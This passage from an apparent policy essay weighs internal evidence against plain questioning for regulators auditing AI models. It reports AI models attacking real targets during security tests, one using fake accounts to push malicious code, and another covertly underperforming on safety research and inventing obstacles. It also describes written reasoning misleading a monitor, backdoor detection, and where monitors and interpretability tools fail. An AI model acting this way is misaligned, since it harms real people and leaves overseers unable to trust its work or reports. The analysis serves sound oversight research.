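In its July statement, Anthropic accepted this and suggested that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that claim in an assessment published on 9 September, conceding that it had inferred too much about what Claude believed from what Claude said. A regulator would have been tempted to make the same inference, and might have had to defend the mistake in court.

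The researchers then measured how closely each activation resembled the average activation before words such as "probably" and "perhaps". In sentences that described the environment as simulated, this similarity was high at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The difference is in the expected direction, but the control rate alone would account for about 70% of the high scores.

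A natural language autoencoder was also used to describe the model's activations in words. The model referred explicitly to a simulation at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the description indicated that something was real, though nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page while the description indicated that the page was real. No control rate is given for comparison with the 19%. The page was in fact real, so the activations may have encoded its real features without the model drawing any conclusion from them.

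The autoencoder also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" for 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 described its actions to the researchers as harmless. Anthropic points out an innocent explanation. The model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated and would probably have carried on, so the phrase may merely summarise the text. A second model involved in the incidents gave a similar result. Of its 300 answers, 225 included a statement that it would not attack a real target. It carried on in 210 of those, and 10 of the 210 showed the signal. The signal was absent from answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is the right comparison, but the sample may have been small. If it consisted of the 15 remaining answers, a signal with a true rate of 5% would be missing from all of them almost half the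 time.

Anthropic calls the internal results inconclusive on their own but "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That seems fair, because Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and better tools would not have settled that disagreement.

### What editing the transcript revealed

The researchers learned more from other experiments in the same assessment. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action the model had taken, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something about the situation stopped it from doing so.

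The researchers also returned to the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, changed the evidence it had seen and let it continue. Stronger signs of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading the package by the original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of continuations.

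This comes close to a causal finding, and it makes the question of what the model believed less important, because raising its stated doubts did not change what it did. The same method showed that when Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a target it had openly described as a real company, its error was about whether it had permission rather than whether the company was real. A record showing that the company had existed for years only reduced the share of continuations in which the model acted against the site from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

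These experiments have weaknesses too. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have encouraged more of it, and other models simulated some of the responses. Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions most, simply because researchers have more experience with them. Yet that reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which would have flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions without access to the reasoning but only about 1% with it.

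The assessment did change decisions, but not because of the activations. Anthropic found no single root cause for the model's biased reasoning. It compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. Mythos 5 averaged 4.1 for biased reasoning and the other version averaged 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst. Anthropic now thinks it was wrong to drop early exercises of this kind from Mythos 5's training, and has expanded them. It has also tightened the isolation and monitoring of its tests. Because it did both, knowing for certain whether the model believed it was in a simulation would probably not have changed Anthropic's response.

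### Better training or better recognition of tests

A separate incident occurred in July, while UK AISI was testing several models on a security challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. UK AISI counted 10 runs out of 122 in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

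UK AISI published its own investigation on the same day. It relied on the model's reasoning, its answers to questions and simulated versions of the challenge. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even when it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A regulator that adopted this rule could make a finding about the conduct without first proving what the model believed.

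UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute repeated the scenario, but said more often that they were being tested. The models may have improved, or they may have attacked less because they noticed the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. A regulator needs to know which is right to decide whether a fix has worked.

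The natural way to try to answer that question is to suppress the model's recognition of a test, as in the Mythos Preview experiment, but the result would be hard to interpret here. In the April audits, suppressing the recognition made the model behave somewhat worse. But in Anthropic's simulated version of the September cases, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions only after saying that the environment was fake. A model may behave better if it thinks its conduct is being graded, but worse if it thinks nobody real can be hurt. Steering against a single direction for "this is a test" could affect both beliefs, so the evaluator would need a separate direction and a control for each.

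### An effect without a known cause

OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-6 Astra. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that the model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the purpose was safety research and about 16% when the purpose was making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

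OpenAI reports that its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. The poor work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but this does not show that the doubts caused it, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI says that for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, an open refusal would arguably have been right.

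The company had the weights, the training history and the people who had built the model, which is more than any regulator is likely to get. An evaluator who expects the weights alone to explain an unwanted behaviour is probably expecting too much. The underperformance was much easier to establish, because it needed only matched tasks and a count. That finding would be enough for a regulator to tell the developer not to rely on the model for safety research without closer checks, but choosing a lasting fix would require knowing the cause.

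### What outsiders can repeat

An outsider with ordinary access to GPT-6 Astra could write matched tasks and look for a similar gap, but would need copies of the model from different points in training to confirm that the gap grew. Outsiders can likewise check only part of the Claude cases. UK AISI could rebuild its scenario and observe Mythos 5. Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack, so anyone can dispute its reading of what the model wrote. But the model's weights are not public, so outsiders cannot recompute the 11.6% or the 19%, or try another layer.

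Anthropic has also signed an agreement with the evaluation group METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic does not mention activations in its description, so it is unclear whether METR can repeat the internal analyses.

In every case, the developer ran the internal analyses and decided what to publish. Not all the published results were flattering. The September assessment reports the control that weakens its evidence about uncertainty and the innocent explanation for the signs of rationalisation. But the April card presents a few flagged training episodes out of many more, so readers can't tell how often the "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model was doing something harmless. A regulator that had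 the model could find out by measuring the same feature on a random sample of transcripts.

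## Comparing internal evidence with plain questioning

Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning showed that it was trying to disguise a leaked answer, and showed this as clearly as any feature in its activations did. Before crediting a result to weight access, an evaluator should therefore check whether someone who could only send the model inputs and read its outputs would have found the same thing. Questioning a model usually costs less than examining its internals and is easier for a second analyst to repeat.

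### What evaluators can do with weights

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued for giving auditors white-box access. They argued that queries can reveal a model's failures but no finite number of queries can rule failures out, and that a model's explanations of its decisions tend not to match how it made them. They want auditors to have the weights for attacks, fine-tuning and interpretability. The case for interpretability is the weakest of the three.

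An attack is an input designed to make a model fail. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of trying changes blindly. This is harder with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but gradient-guided searches still find nonsensical-looking strings that nobody would think to try. Evaluators can also alter the model's activations directly, which makes some failures easier to trigger. They do not always need the target's weights, since several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient-guided search on an open model and trying the result on the closed one.

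Developers train models not to use dangerous abilities, but fine-tuning (a little further training) on a small number of new examples can bring those abilities back. An evaluator can therefore fine-tune a model to check whether it still has them. In the sandbagging game described earlier, fine-tuning on a single worked answer exposed the model called Cedar.

Attacks and fine-tuning both produce behaviour that anyone can observe. A second analyst can paste the attack string into an ordinary interface, or give the fine-tuned model an ordinary test, without interpreting any activations.

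Casper and colleagues illustrate the use of interpretability with a model that may pander to its users' politics. In their example, sample conversations could show that it does, but if no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't than conversations could provide. However, such classifiers, known as probes, can miss information that a model uses. Almost any capable model will also register that a user has called themselves conservative, whether or not it panders, so hardly any models would pass this test. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis has been limited to simple tasks. Their paper is a good argument for giving evaluators access to weights, but it gives much less reason to trust the results of interpretability tools.

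### Pando

If an auditor discovers a model's hidden rule with a sparse autoencoder, the tool may have made the discovery possible, or the auditor might have found the rule by asking the model a better question. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they built a set of model organisms to control for it.

Researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each input lists ten facts. In a scenario about violating a safety policy, for instance, the facts include whether logging is on and how risky the request seems. Each rule is a small decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the risk score is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully. Another third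 learned to give confident explanations that cited only facts the rule ignores, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves.

An automated investigator then received a model's answers to ten randomly chosen inputs and predicted that model's answers to 90 others. The investigator used one language model to guess the rule and another to apply it. Some investigators also received the tested model's explanations or the output of one interpretability tool, always for the same ten inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, each with a margin of error of about two points.

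| Added to the ten answers | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanations | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

When a model explained itself truthfully, plain questioning worked at least as well as any tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. These methods estimate how strongly each fact pushes the model towards yes or no, and relevance patching is the more refined of the two. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any column.

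Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. Whether a fact was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most about 2% of the variation in the sparse autoencoders' scores. An autoencoder feature might show that the model had read about logging, but not whether logging affected the decision.

Prediction accuracy probably understates how useful the gradient methods are. Investigators with relevance patching were much better at naming the facts in the rule, scoring 78.4 out of 100 against 61.6 without a tool when models gave no explanation. The score penalises both missed facts and wrongly named ones. The investigators often still got the exact cut-off values wrong, which lowered their prediction accuracy. A regulator may care more about learning that a model's decision depends on whether logging is on than about predicting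 every decision.

Other results in the paper make the gain look smaller. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that uses only the ten answers and takes a vote among decision trees that fit them. It scored 78.5% on models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching's 78.7%, and 77.1% on models with no explanations. The program had an advantage because its design assumed, correctly, that the rule was a tree. Even so, better analysis of the same ten answers could replace much of what the internal evidence added.

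The gain also shrinks as the investigator asks more questions. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points. A regulator can usually ask thousands of questions and choose them, for instance by changing one fact at a time, whereas *Pando*'s inputs were random. For behaviour that shows up in ordinary answers, 3 to 5 points therefore probably overstates the gain. Better tools might add more, but an AI agent that spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

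### A limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any internal method can help with this kind of prediction:

gain ≤ √(I/2)

The gain is the increase in the best achievable accuracy when the tool's output is available. I is the information the output adds about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the evaluator already has from the input, earlier answers and any explanation. I is measured in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.693 nats.

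If I is 0.005, then √(I/2) is 0.05, so no analysis of the tool's output could raise the best achievable accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. Because the limit scales with the square root of I, a tool that provided a quarter as much information would still have a limit of 2.5 points. Once I reaches 0.5, the limit is 50 points and no longer rules anything out, since guessing already gets at least half of yes-or-no answers right.

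An evaluator can't measure I for a commercial model, so the formula will not settle a dispute with a developer. Its main use is to show that a tool's findings should be compared with what the model's answers already reveal. A tool may reveal a great deal and still add nothing if the answers contain the same information. For example, if a model truthfully states its whole rule, I is zero even for a perfect map of its circuits.

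The limit applies to the best possible analyst. Real analysts miss things, so a tool can also help by pointing to something that a more careful analyst with black-box access could have worked out from the model's answers.

### Language models that read raw weights

In November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what a network was trained to do from its weights alone. In one experiment, it read 17,253 weights as text, with no tools, and named the video game the network played. The paper also reported that Astra found a fault that trapped a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, in loops of repeated reasoning. Astra edited 0.016% of the model's weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. If this ability extended to large models, an evaluator could learn about a model from its file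 without choosing any inputs.

Critics replied within days. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out that the game and Qwen experiments used different methods. Astra worked from raw weights alone in only three experiments, on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it could write Python code, and for the Qwen repair it could also run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

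The game networks were also unusually easy to read because each input is tied to a square on the board and labelled with a type of object. Goedecke (2026) demonstrated in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that three lines of code turn the first layer into a heatmap in which a person can spot Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the team for releasing complete logs but notes that some results rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems.

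In the experiment most relevant to a regulator, Astra had to say which of two versions of a 270-million-weight model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered its users or agreed with them too readily. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports that Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. It succeeded with all three pairs of models once it could write prompts and see the models' attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on the others. Those patterns are internal evidence, but they exist only when someone runs the model.

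Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the work at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra named the right game in all 12 attempts but fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using information in the weights. They then trained networks on three new games. Astra usually identified where things were on the board but missed most of the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes but described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when the player had to stop and hit them. Audits are mostly about what a model does, and Astra tended to get that wrong.

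### Weights against queries in clinical models

These experiments do not show whether Astra needed the weights or only the ability to calculate. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated the two using networks of 105 to 38,401 weights that predict death after a type of brain haemorrhage. They trained the networks on simulated patients and planted a relationship in most of them, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Astra then had either the weights in its prompt and no tools, a calculator that held the weights, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions.

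Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights it was unreliable, finding one of the two kinds of relationship in only one run out of three. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs on networks of up to 38,401 weights and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. In 18 of these 60 calculator runs, Astra was given only the networks' predictions, not their weights, and it did just as well.

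Liu and Yang also tested something closer to a regulator's problem. They trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of the patients, so the network underestimated that group's risk. Astra identified the group in all six runs in which it had a calculator, three with the weights and three without. A simple search program that used only the network's predictions found nearly the same group in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 and the people who wrote it knew what kind of group to look for.

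In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) then trained eight models on real patients' data from a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Using queries alone, Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. For two networks without a planted flaw, they also let Astra see the weights. The simplified description it wrote then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% without the weights. Black-box findings also need checking, however. Of the 1,089 problems that Astra reported and the researchers could check, 60% failed a test the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of these failed because they were real but too small.

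It is hard to know how far these results apply to large language models. According to Willison (2026), the open models Qwen 3.8 Max and Kimi K3 have 2.4 trillion and 2.8 trillion weights. Each is more than 60 million times the size of Liu and Yang's largest network. Even at one token per weight, Qwen 3.8 Max would fill a million-token prompt 2.4 million times, so an evaluator would have to analyse its weights with code.

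The difference in inputs may matter more than the difference in size. A clinical network takes a couple of dozen numbers, so a calculator can run thousands of combinations in moments and return exact predictions. No set of queries comes close to covering everything a person might type into a chatbot. A clinical network also cannot recognise a test and behave differently. Liu and Yang's results are strong evidence that weights add little when queries cover the inputs well, but they do not show whether the same is true when coverage is poor.

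### Giving questioning a fair chance

An evaluator can easily make internal evidence look better than it is by questioning the model badly. When Liu and Yang gave Astra a one-sentence instruction and no tools, it declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks, mostly because it considered them poorly defined. It declined none when given a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue. Liu and Yang also discuss a study by Nusrat and Nusrat in which questioning did worse than reading the weights. They suspect this was because the questioner could make only a limited number of requests and had no tools for calculation.

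A comparison should give black-box testing the same time and computing power as white-box testing, as many queries as the regulator could run, and the best known prompting methods. *AuditBench* shows why the prompting methods matter, because its strongest tools made the model write outside the usual chat format and did not use its activations.

Evaluators who get more access to a model often get other advantages too. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information about the model, and the highest combines white-box access with comprehensive information. The highest level might suit a model with a large jump in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. This is sensible advice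 for evaluating a model well, but if an evaluator at the highest level finds a problem, it will be unclear whether the weights or the extra information led to it.

Some of the obstacles Charnock and colleagues describe have little to do with weights. Safety filters can hide what a model can do, and query limits can make results statistically weak. Two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A regulator could ask for an unfiltered version, more queries and more time before asking for the weights.

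### When a model conceals its behaviour

Questioning works if the behaviour sometimes appears in the answers. The best argument for internal evidence is that the most worrying behaviour might never appear there. A model that recognises a test, or misbehaves only after a secret trigger, may answer every question as a harmless model would. If an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has such a hidden behaviour, no number of these answers will change it. An internal signal that is twice as likely in a model with the behaviour as in one without it would raise the suspicion, though only to 18%.

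*Pando* tested a mild form of concealment, in which models lied about their rule but followed it openly. The models' explanations slightly misled the investigator, but relevance patching still helped. In the 2025 auditing game, descriptions of activations also helped an investigator find a goal the model had learned to hide.

Goworek and colleagues came closer to the hard case by training a 190-million-weight language model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Someone who didn't know the keyword could question the model for a long time without noticing anything. Astra received the weights of this model and a clean one as text, could not run code, and picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs.

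But Astra misunderstood the evidence. A few tokens that rarely appear in normal text had clearly been trained in the poisoned model but looked untouched in the clean one. Astra thought these tokens were the trigger, but they had probably appeared in the gibberish. It never found the keyword or worked out what the model did. When the researchers instead added the poison during a short period of extra training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and coin flips would do at least that well 17% of the time.

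The ten correct answers all concern the same pair of models and use the same clue, so they are closer to one success than ten. Astra also knew that one of the two was poisoned and had a clean model for comparison, neither of which a regulator would normally have. In a harder test, Astra did no better than chance at telling harmless adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, from backdoored ones. At best, a regulator could conclude from a result like the first that something about a model's training looks odd. That could justify a request for the training records, but not a finding that the model has a backdoor.

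The same reasoning applies to monitors that check a model's outputs as it works. If one monitor reads the text and another reads the activations, then

share of bad outputs that both miss = share the text monitor misses × share of those that the activation monitor also misses

Suppose the text monitor misses 20% of bad outputs and the activation monitor catches 30% of all bad outputs. If their errors are independent, together they miss 14% (0.20 × 0.70). If the activation monitor catches only blatant cases that the text monitor also flags, together they still miss 20%. The activation monitor's overall catch rate is therefore a poor measure of what it adds, and an evaluator should test it on the cases the text monitor missed. It also adds false alarms, so a fair comparison should let the text monitor alone flag as many harmless outputs as the two flag together.

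In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattack requests, a probe combined with a language model made fewer errors than either did alone, which suggests that their errors are at least partly independent. But in those tests the user was hiding something, whereas in the sandbagging game the model was. The blue team had good reason not to conclude from Cedar's high deception scores that it was sandbagging, but could have used the scores to decide which model to fine-tune first.

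## Whether a second analyst would reach the same conclusion

A regulator can't safely rely on a finding from a model's internals if the result depends on who did the analysis, even if questioning the model would have missed it. A developer that disputes the finding can hire its own experts, who will choose their own prompts, settings and software. Researchers have studied the effect of such choices most closely for circuits, the parts of a model said to carry out a behaviour, where the effect is large.

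### One model, 7,561 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how often defensible analyses of the same model disagree. The model was GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". The circuit for this task is probably the most studied in any language model, so it should be one of the easier cases.

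An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose a method for scoring connections, a way of disabling them, a set of altered prompts, a measure of performance, a size cut-off, a style of prompt and a random sample of prompts. Mahale took options for each of these seven choices from published work and pre-registered the plan before the main experiment began. The options made 18,480 combinations. One of the seven scoring methods crashed in the published software, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit and 8,279 found none that met the cut-off. A fixed program then translated each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour is (early, middle or late layers) and how widely the circuit spreads through the model.

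Two of these analyses picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of analyses) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) contradicted it by placing the behaviour in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either circuit.

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Judging by the published figures, about two-thirds of the analyses behind the most common statement produced circuits with 10,000 connections, almost a third of the model. Another 2,492 circuits had only 10, and circuits around that size got only about half of the examples right. A careful analyst would probably have rejected many of these small circuits. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from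 the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%.

But that figure overstates the agreement. All the circuits with 5,000 or more connections yielded the same statement, and so did random selections of connections that large, because they touch every part of the model. Agreement at those sizes is therefore uninformative. Excluding circuits that large, the agreement rate calculated from the published figures is about 45% among circuits of the same size.

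The circuits do contain some information. At fixed size, pairs of circuits disagreed about the layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random selections of connections. A regulator would need a good deal more than this improvement over chance.

### The flip rate and the filing criterion

Mahale calls the rate of disagreement the flip rate. It is the probability that two different analyses, drawn at random, give different statements. If there are N analyses, and n_c of them give statement c, then

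F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over all the statements. The modal share, π*, is the share of analyses that give the commonest statement. Mahale proposes that a company may file a statement as evidence, at a tolerance of α, only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six place a behaviour in late layers, three in early layers and one in the middle. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs of analysts who disagree, is 1 − (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 0.6. The modal share, which is the share of analysts who gave the most common answer, also happens to be 0.6. At α = 0.2 the modal share must be at least 0.8, so the evidence fails. With an eight-to-two split, the evidence would pass, although 36% of pairs would still disagree.

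In Mahale's study, the modal share was 0.411, about half of what the loosest tolerance requires. A vaguer statement, with only two possible versions, had a modal share of 0.729, which was still too low.

A regulator can apply the criterion without deciding which analysis is right, but the criterion is easy to game. A company could list ten nearly identical analyses, or file a statement so vague that any circuit would support it. Mahale's protocol requires a citation for every option, which helps with the first problem but not the second. A high modal share also does not show that a statement is true, since all the analyses may share a mistake.

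Mahale wrote the criterion for the documents that companies must file about high-risk AI systems under Annex IV of the EU's AI Act, which asks for a system's "general logic". A regulator's own finding about a general-purpose model differs in two ways. The developer's experts would look for an analysis that reverses the finding, and in a case like Mahale's they could choose from thousands. But a regulator rarely needs to know which layers produce a behaviour. It is more likely to ask whether changing some internal state changes what the model does, and Mahale did not test how stable the answers to such questions are. The 73% is therefore not an estimate of how often a second analyst would overturn a regulator's finding. An evaluator can still use the procedure, by listing the defensible analyses before starting, running them all and reporting how many agree.

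### Why competent analysts find different circuits

More than one circuit can fit the same behaviour. Suppose two components supply the same information and the model needs only one of them. A search that removes components one at a time can remove either but must then keep the other, so two searches can end with different circuits that work equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, which computed XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1), had 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and tens of thousands of ways to interpret them as logical steps.

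Statisticians call this non-identifiability, meaning that the data can't single out one answer, however much of it there is. The forum post *how far can observation take us* adds that comparing the inputs and outputs of rival circuits is not enough to choose between them, even on inputs far from the training data.

Other disagreements come from sampling, which more data can reduce. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effect of a single connection in GPT-2 small varies from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was often about half the average effect, even when they measured the effect exactly. With a popular fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. They then drew 100 random resamples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits shared,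 on average, 56% of the connections found in either circuit, the same measure of overlap used in Mahale's study.

Changing two settings also changed the circuit found in a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights. The new circuit overlapped with the original by 8.6%. One circuit disagreed with the full model on 20% of examples and the other on 19%, so accuracy gave little reason to prefer either. Size again explains part of the difference, since one circuit had 10 connections and the other had 28, so they could overlap by at most 36%.

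The effect of prompt wording is less clear. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits overlapped by 80% on average after the prompts were reworded. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found almost no overlap between two groups of sentence patterns when GPT-2 small had to match a verb to its subject. They compared circuits for single prompts, whereas the earlier study averaged over many, which may explain the difference. If Wu and colleagues are right that a model uses different circuits for different phrasings, the circuit an evaluator finds for a behaviour is only one of several, and switching it off may not stop the behaviour when a user words the request differently.

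Analysts also disagree because they answer slightly different questions. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when they disable everything outside the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) rechecked the GPT-2 circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary, whose originally reported score was 87%. Other reasonable ways of disabling the rest of the model gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

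"Disabling" a component can mean several things. Setting its activation to zero removes everything it contributes, including information that is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing the activation with its average over similar prompts removes only the information that differs between them. A circuit that passes one test can fail the other because it has to do a different job in each.

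Miller and colleagues tested three search methods on two tiny models compiled from known programs. The methods had seemed to make mistakes, but all three found exactly the correct circuit once the researchers defined "correct" with the same kind of replacement that the searches used. So some disagreements would disappear if the analysts first agreed on the question, which is easier for a regulator and a developer to do than agreeing on the answer.

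### Features that depend on a random seed

Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Their training starts from random numbers determined by a "seed". Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the seed. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, 42% of the features in one autoencoder had a close match in the other, compared with only 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was larger. Many of the unmatched features had clear interpretations, so an analyst could easily have based a finding on one.

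If an evaluator reports that a "concealment" feature was active, a developer who disputes the finding can train another autoencoder in the same way and may well find no such feature. That would not show that the evaluator was wrong, but it would raise the question of why anyone should prefer the evaluator's autoencoder to the developer's.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though their definition of a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments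 and punctuation. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so different runs may be dividing up the same information differently.

An evaluator could therefore train several autoencoders and report only the features that recur across them. But the unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. If a model represents a rarely used hidden behaviour with a rarely active feature, this filter might discard the feature the regulator needs.

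### Two published papers in conflict

Expert reviewers have missed disagreements like these. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers on small networks trained to multiply elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering a set of objects. Chughtai and colleagues proposed one mechanism in 2023. In December of that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* proposed another, based on how a group divides into equal-sized blocks. The two explanations conflicted, but both seemed credible.

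In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (October 2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues reconciled two earlier papers. According to Lan and colleagues, both earlier papers were partly right, but their methods differed too much to compare the conclusions directly. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also wrote "compact proofs", which use an explanation of a network to guarantee a minimum level of accuracy. Another analyst can check this guarantee by calculation and does not need to find the explanation persuasive.

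The field did correct itself, which is encouraging. But the correction took about ten months after the second paper, even though the networks were far simpler than any commercial model and all the evidence was public. A developer facing a fine may have only 21 days to reply. If its experts propose a rival mechanism in that time, the dispute is unlikely to be settled before the Commission has to decide.

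### Many circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Different circuits may not matter if they all do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They varied only how common the words were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

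The models appear to copy rare and common words in the same way, even though the circuits for each looked different. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance by themselves. Copying also still worked when the researchers swapped internal activations between rare-word and common-word prompts. They then trained small models to use two separate rules, and the same tests detected the difference, so it is unlikely that the tests can't detect different mechanisms.

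*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked circuits through training in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. It reports that the algorithms stayed the same while the components that carried them out changed.

Mahale answers the objection by comparing which examples each circuit gets right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but two circuits can agree that often by luck if each is right fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

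κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale's value was 0.015, so the circuits succeeded on almost unrelated sets of examples and can't all be interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

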